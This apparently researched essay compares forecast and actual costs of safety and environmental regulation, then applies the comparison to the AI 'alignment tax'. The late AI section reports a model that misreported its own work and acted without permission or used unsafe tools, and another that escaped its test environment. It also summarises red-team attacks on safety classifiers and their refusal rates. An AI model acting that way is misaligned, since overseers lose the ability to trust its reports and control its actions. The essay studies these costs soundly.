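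Two of the seven were permit markets in southern California. In 1993 the regulator predicted that a permit to emit nitrogen oxides in 1999 would cost $11,257, but in 1997 such permits sold for about $1,800. It predicted $2,882 for a 1999 sulfur dioxide permit, and the price in 1997 was $2,400. The 1997 prices reflect what traders expected for 1999, so they are weaker evidence than the actual cost of compliance that year would be.

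A rule that leaves the method open can lower costs because each firm knows its own plants and can choose the cheapest method for them. Suppliers of different methods then have to compete. If firms can sell permits, they also gain from removing more pollution than their neighbors, whereas they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed standard. This freedom also makes costs harder to forecast, because the agency cannot know which methods firms will find.

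Compliance can cost more when plants have no choice of method. From 1978, new coal plants had to remove such a large share of their sulfur dioxide that they needed scrubbers. Their owners could not comply by buying cleaner coal, however cheap it became. Carlson and colleagues estimate that meeting the 1990 limits by forcing plants to install scrubbers would have cost almost $1.6 billion a year more than efficient trading.

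Most of the benefit came from the freedom to switch coal, and comparatively little came from trading, at least at first. Carlson and colleagues expect trading to save $784 million a year in the long run, or 43 percent, compared with a rule that sets the same emission rate for every plant but leaves the method open. But firms spent about $280 million more in 1995 and about $339 million more in 1996 than they would have with efficient trading. Some state regulators had encouraged scrubbers to protect miners of high-sulfur coal, and many firms were still unfamiliar with the market.

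Companies don't always adopt a better method when regulators allow it. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to start metal presses with electronic sensors, which had already raised productivity in Europe. OSHA forecast savings of about $182 million a year against costs of $49 million to $77 million. By 1994 hardly any US factory had adopted the system. OSHA required an independent organization to certify the presses, and no organization wanted the work for fear of expensive lawsuits.

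Airbags are another counterexample, because the freedom to choose let carmakers comply with automatic belts that many drivers disliked. Abeles and colleagues conclude that flexible rules lower costs, but also that the long dispute produced rules with a worse ratio of benefits to costs than the alternatives. Both can be true if flexibility works best when regulators measure the result people want. Avoiding a ton of sulfur dioxide at a given location prevents the same harm whatever method the plant uses, and smokestack monitors record the emissions. Automatic belts and airbags could both satisfy the 1984 rule, but buyers did not consider them equally good.

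### Do mandates cause the savings?

Goodstein and Hodges argue that when firms are required to pollute less, they often invent a new process instead of adding a filter to the old one. In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter proposed that such innovations can offset some or all of the cost of a regulation. Other economists disputed this, because one would expect firms to adopt a process that saves money without being forced to.

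Firms do sometimes miss such savings. Carlson and colleagues estimate that power companies could have saved $443 million in 1995 by switching to low-sulfur coal where it was cheaper, but they saved only a quarter of that. Long-term contracts tied some of them to their old suppliers, and some state rules let them pass fuel costs on to customers. A mandate could push such firms to reconsider what they buy, but deregulating the electricity market would also give them a reason to do so.

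Harrington and colleagues warn that a fall in costs after a rule does not show that the rule produced the innovation. CFCs are the most convincing example of a rule that did, because firms had little reason to develop substitutes for cheap and effective chemicals unless they expected limits. The vinyl chloride rule also probably hastened the spread of stripping, given the timing. But foreign competition gave textile firms a reason to modernize apart from the cotton dust rule, and most of the measured saving for sulfur dioxide came from cheaper fuel.

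The Office of Technology Assessment found that four of the eight OSHA rules it studied, including the one on vinyl chloride, had stimulated new technology with benefits beyond compliance. Under two of the others, the rules on lead and metal presses, the expected technology did not spread. New technology may also come too late to reduce the cost of compliance. Manufacturers eventually built ethylene oxide controls into new hospital sterilizers at little extra cost, but by then most hospitals had already modified their old ones.

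Harrington and colleagues also ask why new technology would so reliably make regulation cheaper than forecast when public construction and weapons projects, which should benefit too, are notorious for costing more. The reason may be that a firm paying for its own compliance keeps whatever it saves, while a contractor whose costs the government reimburses has less reason to economize. If so, the incentive to look for savings is as important as the progress of technology.

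### What delay does to the cost

Suppose an industry protests that a proposed rule would ruin it, and the government postpones the rule for several years. The delay gives the industry time to find cheaper methods, so when the rule takes effect, it costs much less than the industry said. Harrington and colleagues point out that the cost might have been close to the original forecast if the government had acted immediately, so critics who conclude that the industry exaggerated may be wrong.

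The sulfur dioxide figures support this argument. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills to limit these emissions during the 1980s. Carlson and colleagues estimate that the program would cost $1.90 billion a year with 1989 prices and technology, compared with $1.04 billion in their preferred projection. A strict limit that took full effect in 1989 would therefore have cost considerably more than the one Congress phased in.

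California's forecasts also fell over time. In 1990 the state's air regulator expected low-emission technology to add $170 to the cost of a car. By 1994 it expected $114, while an industry estimate was $788, and in 1998 its own survey found $83. For cleaner gasoline, it forecast an extra 12 to 17 cents a gallon in 1991 and 10 cents in 1996. The actual increase in 1998 was 5.4 cents. Later forecasts could draw on what firms had learned, so a study that compares costs only with the first forecast will find a larger error than one that uses later forecasts.

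Extra time alone does not always make compliance cheaper. The US vehicle inspection program started well after its 1992 deadline, and removing each ton of pollution still cost much more than EPA had forecast. Delay also kept airbags expensive, because production stayed small. Firms searched for CFC substitutes while governments were negotiating limits that the firms had good reason to expect. A government can give firms both time and a reason to use it by adopting a rule early and setting a later deadline, as Congress did for sulfur dioxide.

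Waiting also delays the rule's benefits. Burtraw reports an assessment that the sulfur dioxide program would cost about $6 per person in 2010 and prevent deaths valued at about $69 per person. Such valuations are very uncertain. But even if acting earlier had doubled the cost to $12, the estimated benefit would still have been more than five times the cost.

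## Safety and environmental rules that cost more than forecast

A cost forecast based on a known method will be too high if firms find a cheaper one, and too low if the method works worse than expected or the requirements change after work has begun. In the surveys, most of the rules that cost more than forecast were fairly small, but nuclear power plants have exceeded their forecasts by billions of dollars each.

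### Methods that worked worse than expected

Vehicle emission inspections cost more per ton of pollution removed than EPA had forecast, mainly because repairs reduced emissions less than expected. *The Enhanced I/M Program in Arizona* (Harrington, McConnell and Ando, 1999) found that inspections, including motorists' time and travel, made up more than two-thirds of the full cost, and repairs made up the rest. Motorists therefore bore most of the cost whether or not the repairs worked.

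EPA made a similar mistake about aldicarb, a pesticide. In 1988 it estimated that a complete ban would cost $135 million. It correctly predicted how farmers would respond but overestimated how well the substitutes would protect potatoes, which accounted for about 15 percent of aldicarb use. Harrington and colleagues report that a plant virus then spread and that the lost potato harvests alone may have cost more than $100 million. EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

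Agencies also underestimate costs by leaving out part of what a rule covers. In a 1996 paper that Harrington and colleagues summarize, Fraas and Lutter examined five EPA rules on hazardous waste. For three of them, EPA's forecasts omitted wastes such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, because the agency lacked data and was unsure whether the rules would apply to them. The rules did apply, but EPA later exempted these wastes and estimated the saving at $200 million. Fraas and Lutter take that figure to be the cost missing from the original forecasts.

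The high-mounted brake light is a less certain example. NHTSA's error was probably smaller than Harrington and colleagues report; they say the light cost about twice the agency's forecast. For *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data* (Kahane 1989), a contractor took apart 30 production lamps, priced their components and added markups and taxes. The average lamp raised the price of a car by $9.05, and extra fuel and a replacement bulb brought the lifetime cost to $10.48. NHTSA had used prototypes to forecast a cost of $4.86 to $7.95, also in 1987 dollars, so the lifetime cost was about double the low end of the forecast but only a third above the high end.

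Even that comparison may overstate how far the forecast fell short. NHTSA explained in a 1986 letter that its figure was the carmaker's cost of installing the lamp, whereas Kahane's $9.05 is what the buyer paid. A markup of 50 percent would raise the forecast to between $7.29 and $11.93, which includes $9.05.

NHTSA was much further off about how many crashes the lamp would prevent. In trials with taxis and telephone company cars, the lamp had reduced rear-end crashes by about a third. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, found a reduction of 8.5 percent in 1987 and an average of 4.3 percent from 1989 to 1995, perhaps because drivers got used to the lamps. The rule was still worthwhile. Kahane and Hertz estimate that once all cars and light trucks had the lamps, they would prevent $655 million in property damage a year and cost about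 $206 million. NHTSA had also been cautious in applying the trial results to serious crashes. It forecast 40,000 fewer injuries a year, and the later estimate, which includes light trucks, was 58,000 to 70,000.

### Nuclear power in the United States

A forecast of a nuclear plant's cost covers turbines and ordinary concrete as well as safety features, so we cannot tell from an overrun what regulation cost. Several researchers have tried to work out how much of the increase regulation caused.

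In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied the construction cost of 107 US plants, excluding interest. Each time total US nuclear capacity doubled, the cost per unit of capacity rose by 115 percent. Industry guidelines assume that a standard design gets cheaper as companies build more of it, so Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked separately at the four most widely built designs. Costs rose for all four, and for three the first plant was the cheapest.

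Nuclear plants begun after 1970 exceeded their cost forecasts by an average of 241 percent. In 2017 the owners of the VC Summer project in South Carolina abandoned two reactors after spending $9 billion. By 2020 the cost estimate for two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase in the cost of building a reactor of the same design. A government cost database lists many causes, including new safety rules, repeated design changes in response to them, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. It does not show how much each contributed.

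To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Between 1976 and 1987 the design did not change, but the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by about 40 percent, and the amount of concrete by about 50 percent. Productivity also fell in the rest of the construction industry, but only a fifth or a sixth as fast. In interviews, nuclear construction workers said they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of waits for materials or tools, overcrowded work areas, or conflicting crew schedules.

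After 1987 the main cause was a new reactor design that relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling. The design needed a separate steel shell five times as thick as before.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the whole increase to safety inspectors and checks interrupting work on site, about 30 percent to research and redesign, and about 40 percent to other losses of productivity. Regulation's full share could be well above 30 percent, because safety was one aim of the redesign and because the research and redesign category includes paperwork required by new quality standards. Direct spending on the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so the breakdown may be different for the rest of the plant.

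*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examines why some plants cost more than others of the same size and period. It compares two reference plants from 1987, a well-run one that cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months to build, and a typical one that cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Including interest, the difference was $1.31 billion, which the paper's model splits among the parties that caused it.

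| Who caused the extra cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% |
| The nuclear regulator | 22.2% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% |

These percentages are more precise than the evidence behind them. Forsyth and colleagues assume, for example, that the regulator is to blame for all rework caused by starting construction before the design was complete. If they assume less competent subcontractors, the subcontractors' share rises to 38.2 percent. Both plants also had to satisfy the same regulator, so comparing them doesn't show what the rules cost even a well-run project. Still, neither study supports the view that safety rules alone made US plants expensive.

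### Countries where nuclear costs rose less

China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990. Slow projects tend to be expensive, so these countries probably avoided some of the US cost increase. However, Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost data for these countries are largely missing. Earlier research they cite found that costs in Japan were stable from 1980 to 2011, partly because of supportive national policies. In France, costs fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model.

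Repetition also lowered costs for some companies in the United States, even while costs rose across the industry. According to research that Forsyth and colleagues review, construction costs fell by 7 percent each time a design firm doubled the number of plants it had built. Plants whose owners managed construction themselves cost 35 percent less than those whose owners hired an outside manager, but owners who also did the design work paid more.

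Recent nuclear projects in Finland and France have also run late and over budget, and the builders of Hinkley Point C in Britain have raised their cost estimates. These countries have their own regulators, so the overruns cannot all be due to US rules.

### Positive train control

Positive train control uses linked equipment along the track and in the locomotive to automatically slow or stop a train that is going too fast or entering track it has no authority to use. After several serious accidents, Congress passed a law in 2008 requiring the system by the end of 2015 on about 60,000 miles of track, mainly lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals.

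Railroads soon expected to pay more than they had planned. In 2010, when much of the required technology did not yet exist, the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, reported that the freight railroad CSX had raised its cost estimate to $1.2 billion. CSX attributed the increase to the final rule and to the detailed plan it was preparing for the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration.

The requirements also kept changing. The Federal Railroad Administration issued its rule on positive train control in January 2010 and amended it that September. The agency's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2011) proposed more changes, and its *Positive Train Control Systems* (2012) amended the rule again. Some of these changes helped the railroads. In an analysis posted by the Mercatus Center, the agency considered how much they would save if 7,000 to 14,000 miles of track no longer needed the system.

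GAO's *Rail Safety* (2010) called on the Federal Railroad Administration to report on risks to the rollout of positive train control five years before the deadline. By 2013, GAO found that railroads were struggling to meet the deadline and that the agency expected the costs to exceed the safety benefits. More than two years after the original deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) described progress as mixed, with many railroads far behind the leaders.

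It is harder to say how far the total cost exceeded the forecast. The 2018 report gives the agency's estimate of about $14 billion for the whole system, and the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2015) gives the same figure. Both are forecasts, so they cannot show an overrun. Positive train control is therefore strong evidence that immature technology causes delay, but weaker evidence that it raises costs above the forecast.

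Railroads also must keep paying for the system after installing it. The 17 commuter railroads from which GAO obtained complete figures spent a median of about 4 percent of their operating costs on running and maintaining it in 2022. Fifteen of them expected to spend more by 2025, and some said they could not easily predict when they would have to upgrade software or equipment.

### Programs that grew

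People who think the government underestimates regulatory costs often point to whole programs rather than single rules. Their main example, according to Harrington and colleagues, is Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste. Critics say it was meant for Love Canal, a contaminated neighborhood in New York State, and a few other big sites, but expanded enormously.

A cleanup program can cost far more than forecast even if the forecast cost per site was too high. Suppose an agency expects to clean up 10 sites for $30 million each but instead cleans up 1,000 sites for $20 million each. The forecast cost per site was 50 percent too high, yet the program costs $20 billion instead of $300 million. The public also gets 990 more clean sites, so calling the whole difference an overrun would be misleading.

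Sometimes a program costs more because its original goal is harder to reach than expected. Officials thought the country could meet the air quality standards under the 1970 Clean Air Act within a decade. Almost thirty years later, Harrington and colleagues were unsure when, or whether, it would meet them all. They left such programs out of their survey, partly because the claim that a program has outgrown its purpose is hard to state in a testable form.

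### Why public works overrun

Superfund cleanups are also public works, which often cost more than forecast even though better technology should make them cheaper too. Harrington and colleagues describe differences in incentives that partly explain this.

A public agency and its contractor usually both want a project to go ahead, and neither benefits from publicity about its rising cost. A regulated firm, by contrast, will complain about a forecast that is too low. Officials may also underestimate costs on purpose. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public construction between the 1920s and 1960s, is said to have given legislators absurdly low figures to win quick approval, then raised them several-fold once work was under way and the legislators were too committed to stop. A 1992 study found that local officials in eight US cities had underestimated the cost of rail projects and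 greatly overestimated ridership. It attributed this to federal subsidies, which favored expensive construction over buses.

Honest planners can also underestimate costs, because they tend to choose the options that look cheapest. Suppose a planner needs ten components and has two designs to choose from for each. Every design will actually cost $10 million, but each estimate is equally likely to be $8 million or $12 million. The planner picks the design with the lower estimate, which is $8 million three-quarters of the time and $12 million only when both estimates are high, for an average of $9 million. The planner therefore expects to spend about $90 million but spends $100 million, even though the individual estimates were right on average.

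Contracts can make overruns worse. Forsyth and colleagues describe cost-plus contracts, under which the owner covers a contractor's costs and adds a fixed percentage as profit, so the contractor earns more by spending more. A fixed-price contract gives the contractor a reason to save but also makes it pay for other companies' mistakes, which leads to lawsuits. At Vogtle, contractors charged an extra $58 million for excavation, saying the owners had given them incorrect information about the site. The owners paid half, and the contractors sued for the rest. A firm that installs a filter in its own factory has fewer such disputes.

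Public works do not always overrun, however. A 1972 study of federal water projects found a tendency to overestimate construction costs.

### How large indirect costs might be

The forecasts discussed so far mostly cover direct spending. If indirect costs are large, a rule that seemed cheaper than forecast may have been more expensive. The estimate that indirect costs add 30 to 50 percent to direct spending comes from two 1990 studies, one by Hazilla and Kopp and one by Jorgenson and Wilcoxen. Both used models of the whole US economy, in which regulation raises prices in one industry and so changes what people buy and produce in others.

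Adding 30 to 50 percent to what firms spend could cancel an ordinary overestimate. If an agency forecasts $100 million and firms spend $75 million, the total becomes $97.5 million to $112.5 million. But the models estimate the effect of all regulation together, so it would be wrong to add that much to the cost of every rule.

Hidden costs inside regulated firms are just as uncertain, because studies of them conflict. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the low estimate, 80 cents of total cost for each dollar reported, may arise because some equipment that firms report as pollution control also helps production. Such studies cannot isolate the hidden costs of a particular rule, because firms report their pollution-control spending for many rules at once.

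The evidence suggests that these rules usually cause few job losses or plant closures. Harrington and colleagues conclude this from a 1998 study of US industry, and Harrington and Morgenstern give an example from Sweden. When the government banned chlorinated solvents, manufacturers threatened to close plants and move abroad, but almost none closed. However, plants that made a third of the output received exemptions, so the effect of a complete ban is unclear.

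EPA's 1993 rule on coke ovens may have had a larger indirect effect. The technical changes EPA expected did not happen, and the rule seems to have contributed to rising coke imports. People living near US plants got cleaner air, but some of the pollution probably moved to other countries. Direct spending by US firms would not reflect this shift.

### When costs rise instead of falling

Custom work is often expensive even when the product is simple. In 1986 a man in Louisiana asked NHTSA why he had paid $136.18 to have a high-mounted brake light put on his 1984 Cadillac, when he had read that it cost $4 to $7. A factory-installed lamp added about $9 to the price of a new car. Nuclear plants need custom work on a much larger scale. At Vogtle and VC Summer, the builders used prefabricated modules to save labor, but crews still placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate assumed in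 industry guidelines. But custom work doesn't always become more expensive. Power companies also install scrubbers plant by plant, and the cost of scrubbing sulfur dioxide fell by half.

Changes to requirements are especially costly once construction has begun, because crews may have to redo finished work. In the 1970s and 1980s, the US nuclear regulator repeatedly ordered design changes to plants already under construction. A change can make a forecast too low even for mass-produced goods, as it did when governments sped up the phase-out of CFCs. Power companies, by contrast, knew their sulfur dioxide limits years in advance.

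A rule that requires technology that does not yet work can cost either more or less than forecast. The innovation that firms needed arrived quickly under OSHA's vinyl chloride rule but never under its coke oven rule. The outcome also depends on whether firms can switch to another method if the expected one fails. PVC manufacturers could combine stripping with better ventilation and fewer leaks, and each plant could make these changes on its own. A railroad cannot replace part of positive train control as easily, because its locomotives and the equipment along the track have to work together.

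## What safety measures cost in AI systems

Developers can measure part of the alignment tax directly, by testing a model before and after safety training or by counting the computation a safeguard uses. Published figures range from almost nothing to the loss of half a model's score on reasoning tests. The losses from delay are harder to quantify, although in 2026 they became the most visible part of the tax.

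### Paying the tax or reducing it

In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) separates what an AI system is trying to do from how competent it is. A system may try to help its users and fail, and such failures may become rarer as AI improves. But a more competent system isn't necessarily trying to help. There is an alignment tax if someone who insists on a system that reliably tries to do what they want has to accept a less competent one. According to LessWrong, the real tax probably lies between no loss of performance and a total loss.

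One of Christiano's two responses is to get the tax paid, which requires persuading individual developers to accept it or helping a group of them coordinate so that they all do, according to the EA Forum. The other is to reduce the tax. Researchers can do this by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align, or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers already use. Developers also need less persuasion to pay a smaller tax.

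Some of the measures described below stop people from misusing a model without changing what the model is trying to do. They are not alignment in Christiano's sense, but researchers often discuss their cost together with the alignment tax, sometimes as a "safety tax".

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, development cost and delay. He proposed expressing lost performance as extra computation. If the aligned model needs T percent more computation per answer to do as well as the unaligned one, the tax is T percent. A model that has to write two answers and keep the better one to do as well does twice the work, so its tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers for a tenth of its tasks and one for the rest, the tax is 30 percent, because three of the four answers are extra. (Leike gives 40 percent,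 which counts all four.) A tax measured this way can be far above 100 percent, unlike a percentage loss of performance.

A method may have a low cost of one of these kinds and a high cost of another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a similar division. It rates the idea of training advanced systems to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get working.

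### Lost performance

According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues (2021) were the first to study the alignment tax in language models, and reported that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Leike reports that early versions did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

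Later work found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy they tested, but a slight loss remained.

The largest reported losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained three such models to refuse harmful requests. All three were built on the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The paper compared two training sets of 1,000 examples each. In the first, DirectRefusal, every example has the same brief thought followed by a refusal. The second, sampled from the SafeChain dataset, contains long chains of thought. The table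 shows the models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and how often they gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Model | Safety training | GPQA score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.59 | 60.40 |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 0.80 |
| | SafeChain | 51.52 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 55.56 | 50.70 |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.30 |
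| | SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.49 | 29.50 |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.85 | 1.20 |
| | SafeChain | 41.41 | 30.50 |

Huang and colleagues also gave s1.1-32B two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH500. Its average over all three tests fell from 63.4 percent to 32.5 percent after DirectRefusal and to 56.3 percent after SafeChain. The Qwen model had averaged 40.8 percent before reasoning training, so DirectRefusal lowered the average by more than that training had raised it.

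Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable, at least if developers train for one after the other. Their results for SafeChain fit that conclusion less neatly. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA without becoming any safer. The DeepSeek model lost only about one point, which is two questions if they used the 198-question version of the test, but it also became only a little safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's chains of thought, so the examples resembled the model's own output.

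Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had reported that training on it improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues found lower scores on all three tests. Both findings may be correct, since the DeepSeek result suggests that the loss depends heavily on how well the training examples suit the model.

Huang and colleagues also used a simple form of training, with only safety examples and no reasoning problems to preserve the models' reasoning skill. OpenAI had mixed ordinary text into InstructGPT's training for a similar purpose, and DeepSeek says it tried to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the last stage of training R1. In addition, not every answer that Huang and colleagues counted as harmful is a serious danger. The example they print is a request for a Spanish swear word. Their figures are therefore good evidence that crude safety training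 can ruin a reasoning model, but weak evidence of what a careful developer has to give up.

Researchers have since proposed many ways to reduce the loss of ability from safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax* lists several, including RPSA, which leaves the parameters that matter most for reasoning unchanged during training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) aims to make the model safer with no loss of general ability. It first trains the model on examples of reasoning about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and rewards the model for answers that pass automatic checks.

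*SAVeR²* also defines the tax, as the number of points a model's reasoning score falls after safety training, or zero if it doesn't fall. Under this definition, testing can show whether a method has a tax. The 2025 survey instead defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which assumes that all safety training has one. A limitation of the *SAVeR²* definition is that a model that improves gets the same zero as one that stays the same.

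### A loss the developer wanted

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters it planned to publish. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material.

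Moonshot intended this 9.5-point loss, because it wanted to limit misuse of a model that it could not recall once people had downloaded it. The loss is a sign that the measure worked, so it should not be counted as a performance tax. Moonshot would have wanted to avoid weakening the model's other skills. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related data from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The hacking comparison can't show whether ordinary coding suffered. However, the released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent, so any damage was probably small.

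The measure also achieved fairly little. It lowered the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent. Removing the data therefore reduced the new model's gain over Kimi K3 by about a sixth. Removing more data might have done more damage to useful skills, because some of the skills that help a model exploit a flaw also help it find and repair one. Maier reports that Moonshot defends open release partly by arguing that it helps defenders, such as teams checking old code.

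### Extra computation and refusals

Some safeguards check a model's conversations without changing the model. Anthropic trains separate models, called classifiers, to detect requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computation. The company built the next version from a smaller model. That version added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the main model and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

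The 2026 version adds only about 1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company achieved this and compares four designs. The researchers paid people to attack each design, and recorded a high-risk weakness whenever an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

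| Design | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, better classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

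The computation used by Anthropic's classifiers rose before it fell. Anthropic first wanted a classifier that was harder to fool, and the one that could read both sides of a conversation used 50 percent more computation than the old design. Most of the later saving came from no longer running a computationally intensive classifier on everything. In the third design, a classifier that uses little computation screens every conversation and passes about 10 percent to a better one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it passes on suspicious conversations without refusing them. Newer models and better engineering also helped, and had already cut the better classifier's computation to a third of its earlier level.

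For the last design, Anthropic replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing an answer. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe passed only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the better classifier.

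These figures agree, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 is about 0.8. But Anthropic's 1 percent is for guarding Claude Opus 4, and a classifier of the same size would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model. The system also covers only a few kinds of weapons, and other dangers would need their own classifiers.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The first figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and the second from a month of traffic to a different model. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the final design refuses slightly more than the one before it. In tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific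 requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may be refused far more often than average.

Anthropic does not seem to have saved computation by accepting weaker protection. Attackers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt 2025 design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final design. If the two designs were equally weak, attackers would be expected to find 3.7 in the final design, with a roughly 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The final design is therefore probably stronger, but attackers found too few weaknesses to show by how much.

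### Development cost

Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. This covers software, researchers, computation and the people who wrote and rated answers. Most of these costs don't depend on the size of the model, so the same work would have cost only 0.5 to 2 percent as much as a model ten times as expensive. Leike adds that companies assign larger teams to align larger models, so the percentage may not fall that far.

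Safety training can take very little computing time. Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on eight high-end processors to train with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain. DirectRefusal was faster but did far more damage to the model's reasoning, so a developer who compared only training times would choose badly. Testing takes more labor. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier design, or about 43 forty-hour weeks, and the paper about it has 29 authors.

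None of these figures includes general alignment research. Leike argues that finding a solution that works for AI systems of any ability would be a one-time expense, and that it shouldn't be counted in the cost of current models, which don't need such a solution.

### Delay

When OpenAI first aligned GPT-3, collecting examples, training and testing took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of its data and code. Leike warned that this saving might not last. People can't easily judge a model's answers to problems too hard for them, so more capable models would need new methods, which developers would have to build first.

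Safety testing can also delay a release when a finished model fails, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it in September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission or to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

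In August, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The pause included the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

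The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. OpenAI announced a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement, but nobody outside the company knows when that model would have appeared without the delay. Estimating the lost revenue would also require knowing how many customers would have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra in the meantime, and how many would have left after it misled them. A company that cared only about sales might well hold back such a model too. In that case, part of the delay is ordinary quality control, and counting all of it would overstate the alignment tax.

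### How large a tax a developer can bear

Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. These safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and its competitors became more popular. As Leike acknowledges, the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

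OpenAI makes a similar argument about delay. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and says that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. It has therefore proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed level of ability. This is Christiano's first response, in which a group of companies agrees to pay the alignment tax together. The proposal doesn't specify the levels or how a company would pass. OpenAI also has an interest in rivals slowing down when it does, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

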